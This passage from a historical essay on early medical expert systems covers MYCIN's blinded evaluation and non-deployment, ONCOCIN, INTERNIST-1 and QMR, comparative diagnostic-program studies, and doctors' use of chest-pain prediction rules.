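MYCIN's developers were discouraged, because they had thought that most experts should approve of its advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used it on patients. However, they did not know how a human specialist would have scored. The judges also knew that the advice came from a computer, and some may have held it to a stricter standard. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

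### The blinded meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, solved both problems by hiding MYCIN's prescriptions among those written by people. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. They had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. The investigators wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment. They ran the summaries through MYCIN and gave them to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

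Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They received the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each specialist wrote down their own choice of treatment and rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

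| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
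| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, as did three of the faculty members and the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors did so by prescribing heavily, giving two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed only one drug or none. MYCIN prescribed fewer drugs, which probably lowered its approval somewhat. In all three cases where it did not win the approval of a majority of judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these, four judges had also chosen penicillin alone, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN down.

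The study is good evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for difficult cases about as well as Stanford's specialists when both worked from the same written summary, but it does not show that MYCIN was better. The investigators found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. MYCIN's perfect record on treatable organisms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that missed the organism in a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of missing none in ten.

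Yu and colleagues chose difficult cases because a run of ordinary admissions might have been too uniform to test either the program or the doctors. As a result, the study provides little evidence about ordinary patients, including those who need no antibiotic. Like any test on written cases, it also could not show whether doctors would have followed the advice.

### Why the best score was only 65%

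At Leeds, an operation often settled the diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues had no such check on a prescription, because the organism that later grows in the laboratory doesn't show whether the first treatment was right. A doctor who covers the four most likely organisms has not necessarily made a mistake if the cause is a rare fifth. Yu and colleagues therefore had to rely on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed.

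*The Problem of Evaluation* includes a later analysis of the ratings, which found that any two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. The judges reached no two-thirds majority for or against 53 of the 100 prescriptions. In 15 of the 800 ratings, a judge rejected the treatment he or she had recommended. With this much disagreement, no prescriber could have scored close to 100%, and the 90% target was probably unrealistic.

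The same analysis scored the judges' own recommendations against one another's opinions. The judges averaged 70%, and four of the eight did better than MYCIN. Their scores may be inflated, because they could have looked through the ten prescriptions before settling on their own. Still, the results suggest that a score slightly above 65% was possible.

### Why Stanford never put MYCIN on the wards

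MYCIN never entered routine use. Its builders planned to test it on the wards but decided not to, even though the program worked and a trial would have taken little extra effort. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that they expected doctors to reject it "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

MYCIN failed to change clinical practice partly because doctors did not feel a need for it. Studies showed that they often prescribed antibiotics badly, but most were satisfied with their choices. Using MYCIN would also have added to their work. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them asking for laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. The builders considered connecting the machines but lacked the money, and they doubted that a shared research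 computer could ever serve doctors reliably. When that computer was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City later avoided the retyping by building an antibiotic adviser into the system that already stored its patients' results.

The project was also running out of people and money. Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, its infectious disease experts, were leaving Stanford, and the rules still covered only part of their specialty. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product, and other agencies would pay only for the computer science, so after the first three years only the computer science had funding. To run MYCIN on ordinary hospital machines, the builders would have had to rewrite it in another programming language, but they admit that they had lost enthusiasm for implementation and preferred to work on the program's scientific shortcomings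 in new systems.

Work on MYCIN stopped in 1978. Within five years its rules were badly out of date, partly because a new generation of antibiotics called cephalosporins had changed the treatment of many common infections. A hospital that adopted MYCIN would have needed specialists to keep revising the rules.

This account comes from the builders, who were explaining their own decision several years later. It convincingly explains why they stopped, since some of the reasons do them little credit. It is weaker evidence about doctors, because the builders only predicted that doctors would reject the program. Doctors never had the chance to refuse MYCIN, although it is often cited as an accurate system that they refused to use.

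MYCIN's builders do not mention lawsuits among their reasons why it stayed out of hospitals, although fear of lawsuits is another common explanation. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions liability only as one reason why doctors need explanations, because a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. The group knew about the legal issue, since Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the open questions in 1979. But the project ended before any hospital had to decide who would be responsible for the program's mistakes, a question that lawyers and regulators took up later.

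### What doctors said they wanted

In 1980 the Stanford group tested its intuition about explanations, but only by asking doctors for their opinions. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians, of whom 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing and 61 were other doctors on Stanford's faculty or practising nearby. The doctors rated 15 possible requirements for an advice program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

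| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to the doctor | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show common sense | 0.75 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Accept spoken commands instead of typing | 0.26 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

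The doctors cared most that a program could explain its advice, and they did not demand perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. They also found little sign that doctors feared for their jobs or their standing with patients. On average, the doctors thought it slightly unlikely that such programs would cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice. They were more worried about government control, higher costs and patients who would blame the computer for errors.

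The low rating for ease of use is hard to reconcile with the complaints about time from doctors who had used the Leeds program. The Stanford doctors were mostly judging programs they had never used, and they thought it very unlikely that computers would waste their time. People may misjudge how much a few extra minutes will bother them on a busy day. The survey is therefore better evidence of what doctors find attractive in principle than of what would make them use a program.

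The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts too. More than half the doctors had chosen to attend a course on the subject, and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. Doctors in private practice, for whom MYCIN was largely designed, had lower expectations than academics. However, *Why doctors don't use computers*, a study of a hospital information system, found that doctors' attitudes significantly affected how much they used it.

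### ONCOCIN in the cancer clinic

Shortliffe's group had already begun a new system in July 1979, and chose a task that would avoid MYCIN's practical problems. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in clinical trials. According to *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981), each trial had a written protocol, often 40 to 60 pages long, that set out the drugs, doses and tests, and a large cancer centre might run 30 to 60 trials at once. The paper reports that busy doctors often relied on memory, so some patients received too much or too little of a drug, and the trial records had gaps.

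Doctors clearly needed help, and much of the knowledge was already on paper. Under one typical rule, if the doctor has had to stop a course of treatment early, the next course uses 75% of the previous dose, provided the patient's blood counts are good enough. Shortliffe and colleagues could not simply put such rules into EMYCIN, because it dealt with a patient at a single moment, while ONCOCIN had to follow blood counts and doses over many months of visits.

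Before designing the screen, the group studied how information moved through the clinic. Doctors there already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit, with a column for each date. ONCOCIN showed the same sheet on a terminal, and doctors completed it with a special 21-key pad, with numbers arranged like those on a push-button telephone. They could enter findings in any order and leave most of them blank. A separate program worked out the treatment while they typed, so the recommended doses were usually ready for them to accept or change when they finished. The process took five to seven minutes and replaced paperwork they already had to do.

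Stanford's oncology clinic began using ONCOCIN in May 1981, at first on three mornings a week. The doctors soon found faults that the designers had not foreseen. The program interrupted them with extra questions and required a justification even when they changed a dose slightly to suit the size of a pill. The designers fixed both problems. They also added a small printer that produced the doctor's visit note. This saved dictation time and immediately made the system more attractive, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. A data manager, whose role the designers called crucial, trained the doctors and was on hand whenever the system was running.

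The group published two evaluations of ONCOCIN in 1985. Kent and colleagues found that doctors recorded more of the data that the trials required when they used the program. Hickam and colleagues asked cancer specialists to compare its treatment advice with what the clinic's doctors had done, and the specialists rated the two about equally. The clearest benefit was therefore more complete records, and neither study showed that patients did better.

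In 1984 ONCOCIN's builders expected to integrate it fully into the clinic within a few years and then offer it to other hospitals on single-user workstations. It did not spread this way. I know of no study that tested why, but the conditions at Stanford would have been hard to reproduce.

ONCOCIN handled only a few of the clinic's protocols, so its use remained an exception even there. Turning the most complex protocol into rules had taken a month, and a hospital would have had to repeat this work as trials ended and new ones began. The hospital would also have needed expensive specialised computers, a data manager and oncologists willing to settle questions that the written protocols left open.

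## INTERNIST-1, QMR and the attempt to diagnose all of internal medicine, 1973 to 1999

The Leeds program and MYCIN each covered a small part of medicine. At the University of Pittsburgh, Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller set out to cover all of internal medicine, roughly the non-surgical diseases of adults, with one program, INTERNIST-1.

According to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010), Myers had a photographic memory, and the best clinicians brought him their most puzzling cases. He had headed Pittsburgh's department of medicine for fifteen years. Pople, a computer scientist, studied Myers's reasoning by having him think aloud while solving hard cases. Their first program worked from the mechanisms of disease, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings, and they gave it up after a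 year. Miller joined as a medical student in March 1973, just as they were turning to a simpler method that Myers had suggested. The new program would compare the patient's findings with a stored description of every disease.

### Disease profiles and their three numbers

In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) call each description a disease profile, which lists the symptoms, signs, test results and background facts that doctors have reported in patients with the disease. By 1982 the knowledge base held more than 500 profiles and about 3,550 findings. The program used three numbers to weigh the findings.

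- Evoking strength (0 to 5) is how strongly a finding suggests a particular disease. At 0 the finding is too common to suggest anything, and at 5 it occurs in no other disease.
- Frequency (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding, from rarely to essentially always.
- Import (1 to 5) is how badly a finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. Doctors can easily disregard a finding with an import of 1, but the final diagnoses must account for one with an import of 5.

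Evoking strength is similar to positive predictive value, and frequency is similar to sensitivity. The two can differ a great deal. Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, lose their appetite, so loss of appetite has a frequency of 4. Its evoking strength is 0 because so many other illnesses also cause it.

The program converted these numbers into points on a steep scale.

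| Number | Evoking strength, if the patient has the finding | Frequency, if the patient lacks it | Import, if the disease does not explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The next table scores an invented patient against the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis. The patient also has a swollen knee, which is not in the profile, and the import of 3 given to that finding is a guess.

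| Patient's finding | Number used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Liver enzyme SGOT between 120 and 400 | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Loss of appetite | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| No fever | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Swollen knee | Import 3 | −10 |
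| Total | | 10 |

In essentially all patients with alcoholic hepatitis, white blood cells called neutrophils gather in one part of the liver. This finding has an evoking strength of 3 and a frequency of 5, so a liver biopsy would raise the score by 20 points if it showed the finding and lower it by 30 if it did not.

### From scores to diagnoses

A score of 10 means little without the other scores, because the program used scores only to measure how far one disease led its competitors. It therefore had to work out which diseases were competing to explain the same findings and which might be present together. It treated two diseases as competitors if every finding left unexplained by one was also left unexplained by the other. In the example, alcoholic hepatitis leaves only the knee unexplained. A gallstone in the bile duct would leave both the knee and the alcoholism unexplained, so it competes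 with hepatitis. Gout would explain the knee but not the jaundice, so the patient might have gout as well, and the program would consider it later.

If the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program accepted it as a diagnosis. If the lead was smaller, it asked for more information. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, for instance, it asked about findings that those diseases nearly always produce, to try to eliminate some of them. It began with the patient's history and moved on to laboratory tests only when it ran out of cheaper questions.

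After accepting a diagnosis, the program set aside the findings that the disease explained, gave bonus points to related diseases and started again on the remaining findings. It could therefore make several diagnoses in one patient, unlike the Leeds program, but it could not withdraw a diagnosis when contrary evidence appeared. Szolovits and Pauker write in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* that the method worked well for diseases with separate sets of findings, but was weak at recognising clusters of related ones, such as the many effects of an illness that attacks several organs.

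### The 1982 evaluation

Miller and his co-authors tested the program on case records from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each, an invited expert works through a difficult case in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then gives the diagnosis. The team had not used that year's cases while building the program. They went through 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

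| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating clinicians | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, but only as the likeliest of several | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 did impressively for a program that added up rough scores. It found 58% of the diagnoses, compared with 65% for the treating clinicians and 81% for the experts. It was clearly behind the experts, but it found only three fewer diagnoses than the clinicians, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

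The test favored the program, though, because it excluded cases with diagnoses missing from the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three diagnoses and each has a 75% chance of being covered, the chance that all three are covered is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. It was reasonable to exclude cases the program didn't cover from a test of its reasoning, but a doctor with a new patient can't exclude them. Members of the project had also read the correct diagnoses while selecting cases, before anyone entered the findings, which might have influenced how they described the patients to the program.

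The paper called INTERNIST-1 too unreliable to use on patients and described its faults in detail.

- Time. All the findings went into one list, whatever order they had appeared in. Miller later gave the example of pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, which suggests appendicitis. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation, might have pain in the same two places in the opposite order and over a much longer period. Apart from one entry for acute or chronic pain, the two descriptions would look the same to the program.
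- Severity. Two of the errors arose because the program did not recognise how severe something was. One involved a low level of potassium in the blood.
- Anatomy. In one patient a swollen organ was pressing on the stomach. INTERNIST-1 could not tell whether it was the liver or the pancreas, and diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis.
- Cause. The commonest fault, with six occurrences, was to give a finding the wrong explanation. In one case the program let a brain disorder due to liver failure account for low potassium. Low potassium can help to bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause.

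Like the Leeds program, INTERNIST-1 counted related findings twice. Excess bilirubin, a yellow pigment that the liver normally clears, adds 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis when it is found in the blood and another 10 when it is found in the urine. Jaundice and dark urine, which have the same cause, add 4 points each. One abnormality therefore adds 28 points, almost a third of the lead needed for a diagnosis.

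Pople began designing a successor, CADUCEUS, that would represent causes, timing and severity. It needed far more detail about every disease, and published reports seldom described consistently how an illness developed over time. Myers eventually said he had put ten years into the existing knowledge base and did not have another hundred for the new one.

### The time it took to use and maintain

An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, even longer than MYCIN's slow consultations. The doctor had to translate the patient's story into the program's vocabulary, type it in and wait while the program worked through the case. Hardly any doctors could have tried it anyway, because it ran on a shared research computer at Stanford and only people with a government research grant could get an account.

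The knowledge base took much more work. Myers included a finding in a profile only if two separate groups had reported it in their own patients, rather than relying on his memory. For each disease, a contributor read 50 to 250 articles, which took two to four weeks of full-time work, and then defended a draft profile in a seminar led by Myers. The average profile had 85 findings. By 2010, Miller put the total effort at about 50 person-years. This is plausible, since 600 profiles at two to four weeks each would take roughly 25 to 50 person-years, not counting maintenance.

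Miller estimates that 1% to 3% of the known findings of a typical disease change each year. Across 600 diseases, that is about 500 to 1,500 corrections a year. The team also reran its textbook cases every two or three years to check whether correcting one disease's profile had made the program perform worse on another. This was still easier than keeping up with treatments. Miller notes that drugs and preferred therapies can change within a few years, as happened with MYCIN's rules, while the effects of an untreated illness change over decades.

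Other people could write the profiles if they followed the same procedure. Specialists at seven distant sites produced very similar profiles after reading the same 109 articles about abscesses near the kidney. But the Pittsburgh project had relied heavily on students and young doctors who volunteered because of Myers's reputation, and an ordinary hospital or software company could not expect such volunteers. Research agencies would not pay for upkeep indefinitely because they saw it as continuing development rather than research.

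### The Greek Oracle and the toolkit

By the mid-1980s Miller had decided that the program's main need was not better reasoning. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that early developers, themselves included, had contributed to the lack of acceptance by choosing too ambitious a model of how a program should help. In this Greek Oracle model, the doctor gives the program the whole case and waits for the answer.

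Miller objected that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. A doctor may have a good idea of the diagnosis and want to know what else could cause one odd result, or which test would settle the diagnosis. An hour-long consultation that starts from nothing answers such questions poorly. It also makes no use of what the doctor knows about the timing and severity of the illness, which INTERNIST-1 could not represent. A doctor who remains in charge can make up for some of the program's faults.

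Miller and Fred Masarie, a former surgical trainee, therefore kept the knowledge base and wrote a new program around it for personal computers, called Quick Medical Reference (QMR). It was a set of tools, most of which took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

At its simplest, QMR was an electronic textbook in which a doctor could look up the most common findings of a disease such as gout, or the diseases that resemble it. Another tool took a few findings and looked for diseases, or combinations of related diseases, that fitted them. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it listed 135 possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart at the top. The doctor could propose a diagnosis and see which findings supported it, which were missing and what to check next. QMR also offered a full consultation.

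### The argument that the programs were not good enough

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) asked in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* why, after decades of promises, few if any programs were acting as consultants to doctors. They answered that none was reliable enough.

In their view, rule-based programs like MYCIN became unpredictable as they grew, because a new rule could interact with old ones in ways its author had not foreseen. Such programs had succeeded at jobs like finding faults in telephone lines, where the subject was narrow and an occasional failure did little harm. A wrong diagnosis in a seriously ill patient could do far more harm. Programs that compared patients with disease profiles had trouble when a disease took an unusual form or changed over time, when a second disease altered the findings, or when the patient had already been treated.

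Szolovits and Pauker illustrate the last two problems with a patient who has one disease that raises the level of a substance in the blood and another that lowers it. The level may be normal, but neither disease's profile would list a normal level. Treatment often makes abnormal results normal too, because doctors give it to correct them, and most patients with an identified disease are being treated.

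Schwartz and colleagues argued that the remedy was to give programs knowledge of how diseases cause their effects. This knowledge would also let programs justify their conclusions, which they would have to do before doctors could reasonably rely on them. Experimental programs of this kind existed but could be too slow to be practical, and Schwartz and colleagues did not expect programs that could greatly assist doctors much before 2000.

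The two papers overlap. Schwartz and colleagues thought that INTERNIST-1's knowledge base could already help doctors look things up, check their plans, and make sure they had not overlooked a possible diagnosis, which is close to a description of QMR. They disagreed with Miller and Masarie about what was holding the programs back. If the main fault was the oracle model, a program with INTERNIST-1's knowledge should help doctors noticeably once they controlled it. If it was unreliability, changing the program's role could bring only limited improvement, because its suggestions would still be wrong too often.

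### Four programs and 105 cases

By the early 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale, and outsiders could compare them. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. DXplain came from Massachusetts General Hospital and, like QMR, weighed the links between findings and diseases without calculating true probabilities. Homer Warner, the cardiologist who had applied Bayes's theorem to heart disease in 1961, developed Iliad. For the test, ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable for each.

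The programs included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. Only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant, so a doctor would have had to read about two to four irrelevant suggestions for each relevant one. On average, each program also missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable. An accompanying editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Kassirer, 1994), gave the programs a C.

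But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but judged relevant when they saw them. This is the study's best evidence for the toolkit model, because even a program that would be dangerous as an oracle could remind an expert of a possible diagnosis. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited doctors who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest. However, the relevant suggestions were not necessarily correct, and the study did not show whether they would have changed any patient's care.

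### QMR on ordinary hospital patients

In 1995 and 1996 researchers in Calgary, Canada, tested QMR on cases that were more ordinary than expert-written summaries of hard ones. They reviewed the charts of 1,144 consecutive patients on a teaching ward and found 154 who had arrived with an undiagnosed illness and whose final diagnosis was certain. Two doctors who knew QMR but were not experts in it entered what had been known when each patient was referred. Neither doctor knew the final diagnoses.

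One doctor got the correct diagnosis among QMR's top five in 40% of cases and the other in 36%. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 65% of cases, but some lists had more than 150 entries. Gaps in the knowledge base explain only a little of the low success rate. The knowledge base contained the correct diagnosis for 137 of the 154 cases, and in those the two doctors' top-five rates were only 45% and 41%.

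QMR sometimes succeeded on rare diseases and failed on more common ones. It correctly put thoracic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection of the chest, at the top of its list for a 75-year-old man. For a woman with fever, nausea and lower abdominal pain, it ranked the correct diagnosis, an abscess of the fallopian tube and ovary, 156th. Another patient had diabetes with many complications and had developed fever, arthritis and confusion. QMR listed 85 possibilities but missed the bacterial infection of his blood and joints, though the researchers thought a clinician would have recognised the signs of infection at once. Schwartz and colleagues had warned about patients like him, who have one disease on top of another.

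QMR had done far better in an earlier test, listing the correct diagnosis in its top five in 93% of 27 published cases. The users in that test entered all the information that eventually became available. The cases were different, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the information missing in the Calgary study. However, doctors want help with a diagnosis early on, before the decisive test results arrive. The Calgary study did not test doctors on the same limited information, so it cannot show that QMR did worse than they would have.

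### Doctors with and without the programs

QMR was meant to be used by a doctor working on a case, but neither study tested a doctor and a program together. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) did so in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, with 216 participants at three university medical centres that had played no part in building the programs. The participants were equal numbers of faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students. After training, each worked through nine difficult cases based on real patients, listing possible diagnoses first without help and then after using either QMR or Iliad.

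Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the program and 45.4% afterwards. After the consultation, they added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it from their lists in 117, about half as many.

Even this modest gain may overstate the programs' benefit. No comparison group reconsidered the cases without a program, and a second look might have helped a little by itself. Everyone was also required to consult the program. If doctors had consulted it only about a third of the time, as Kouri and colleagues found for other kinds of decision support, the gain of 5.9 percentage points would have shrunk to about two.

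Students gained more than residents and faculty, and Friedman and colleagues suggested that the programs might be useful in education. QMR also helped more than Iliad, although Iliad covered 920 diseases and QMR covered 623. Covering more diseases was evidently not enough to make a program more helpful. The redesign may partly explain QMR's lead, but the study did not test which features mattered.

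*Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) examined why a consultation helps by having 108 physicians use QMR on written cases. The physicians did better on cases where the program could supply better information, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when it was on the screen. They could also use a good suggestion that came with irrelevant ones. The study had no comparison group without QMR, but the researchers had sorted the cases beforehand by difficulty and by how well QMR was likely to do, so they did not fit the categories to the results.

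On balance the evidence favours the 1987 argument, but Miller and Masarie were right in an important prediction, that doctors could get some benefit from a program that was often wrong. How much they benefited depended on the quality of its suggestions, which were not very good for ordinary patients with incomplete information. A busy doctor could reasonably have decided that a gain of this size was not worth the typing.

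Data entry may have been the bigger obstacle. Szolovits had co-written the 1987 article, but by the early 1990s he and Pauker wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation was that programs had no access to patients' data and did not fit into the doctor's day. Doctors had to enter the facts by hand, using a different vocabulary for each program. QMR's quicker tools reduced this work but did not eliminate it.

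QMR also depended on doctors realising they needed help. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* cites a trial of Isabel, a later diagnostic program, in which junior doctors treating children sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time. The paper also points out that doctors form their first ideas within seconds of meeting a patient, and that these ideas guide which facts they collect. By the time they have enough to enter into a program, they may already have failed to collect the fact that would have pointed to the right disease.

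### What became of QMR, Iliad and DXplain

Masarie left the university in 1990 to start a company that sold QMR. First DataBank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company a year or two later. *Software Reviews* (1997), a column in the *Journal of Family Practice*, listed QMR at $495 and rated it "marginal to good". Sales eventually faltered, and by 2010 QMR was no longer on the market.

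Miller hypothesizes that the company did not train its customers well enough. Before the sale, the Pittsburgh team had given free copies of QMR to doctors who attended three half-day sessions at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. The team found that even very capable doctors could not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture and demonstration. The doctors expected functions it lacked and overlooked functions it had, and only those who worked on their own problems beside an experienced user went on to use it for long. Miller's explanation is plausible, but he was one of QMR's authors, and doctors who had learned to use it properly might still have found it useful too rarely.

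Iliad also went off the market. DXplain lasted much longer and stayed with the institution that built it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* reports that Mass General Brigham, the health system that includes Massachusetts General Hospital, has had it since 1984. In a study published in May 2025, researchers there gave 36 cases to DXplain and two language models, ChatGPT and Gemini. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72% of cases, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%. Without laboratory results, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. DXplain's lead over ChatGPT with laboratory results was three cases, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

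Mass General Brigham's *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI* describes early work on combining the two kinds of program. A language model would read the doctor's ordinary notes, pick out the findings and pass them to DXplain, so the doctor would not have to translate the case by hand.

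## Accurate prediction rules that doctors were given and did not follow, 1954 to 2007

Doctors who avoided QMR and similar programs may have been put off more by the typing than by the advice. Prediction rules are a better test of whether doctors resisted the advice itself. A prediction rule is a short formula, table or series of questions that turns a few facts about a patient into a probability or a risk group. Many fit on a pocket card and take less than a minute to apply, so if doctors ignored accurate ones, slow computers could not be the reason.

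### Clinical against statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book on whether experts or formulas make better forecasts about people. In clinical prediction a person weighs the facts and reaches a judgement, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole and which students would do well in training. The formula was more accurate in about half of them, the two were roughly equal in most of the others, and no sound study clearly favoured the clinician.

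*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, compared the predictions of clinicians and formulas across 136 studies in medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of counting, while the clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The formulas were still more accurate when the clinicians were experienced, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

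These are good reasons to take a formula seriously. But in many of the studies neither method was clearly more accurate, and a better forecast does not always lead to a better decision. Researchers studying chest pain were able to check whether better forecasts improved decisions.

### Goldman's rule for chest pain

An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to choose between the coronary care unit, an ordinary ward and home. In 1982 the cardiologist Lee Goldman and colleagues published a first version of a rule to help with this choice. Their paper, *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients*, says that fear of missing a high-risk patient led hospitals to encourage admission whenever the diagnosis was uncertain. As a result, many patients in coronary care units had not had a heart attack.

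The group built the rule by recursive partitioning, in which a computer searches past cases for the yes-or-no question that best separates patients who had a heart attack from those who did not, then repeats the search within each resulting subgroup, and so on. Because the computer does this in advance, the doctor only has to follow a branching set of questions about the patient's symptoms, history and electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

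In *A Computer Protocol to Predict Myocardial Infarction in Emergency Department Patients*, Goldman, Cook and colleagues (1988) derived a new version of the rule from 1,379 patients and tested it on 4,770 others at six hospitals, four of them community hospitals. They compared the rule's predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to admit to the coronary care unit. The rule had a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 74%, compared with 87.8% and 71% for the doctors. Following the rule alone would have reduced coronary care admissions among patients without a heart attack by 11.5%, without excluding more of the patients who developed emergencies.

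Unlike the Leeds program, the rule had kept its accuracy in new hospitals. But its advantage over doctors was small, and Goldman and colleagues wrote that only further study could show whether doctors would do better with its help.

### What doctors did with the estimates

At one university hospital, investigators attached a chest pain rule to the back of the emergency department's data forms and left doctors free to use it. The doctors reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients and changing their decision for one. Those who disregarded it mostly said they were confident without it or had no time. Senior doctors were less likely to use it than junior ones.

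In *Failure of Information as an Intervention to Modify Clinical Management*, Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) gave doctors at an urban teaching hospital a risk estimate for each patient and a recommendation on where to send them, so the doctors did not have to calculate the risk themselves. Doctors received this information on flowsheets and stickers in the emergency department, and again before morning rounds if the patient was admitted. The trial included 1,921 patients and alternated five-week periods with and without the information, separated by two-week gaps.

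| | With the information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 52% | 51% |
| Admitted to coronary care | 10% | 10% |
| Average stay | 4.9 days | 4.9 days |
| Average cost | $7,822 | $7,955 |

Low-risk patients, for whom the advice should have mattered most, fared no differently. Lee and colleagues concluded that information without direct human contact had not affected care.

The coronary care figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trial of this size would probably have missed the 11.5% cut that Goldman's group had projected. Doctors at this hospital already sent only a tenth of patients to the unit, and the cut would have lowered that to about 9%. Hospital admissions had much more room to fall, but they did not fall either.

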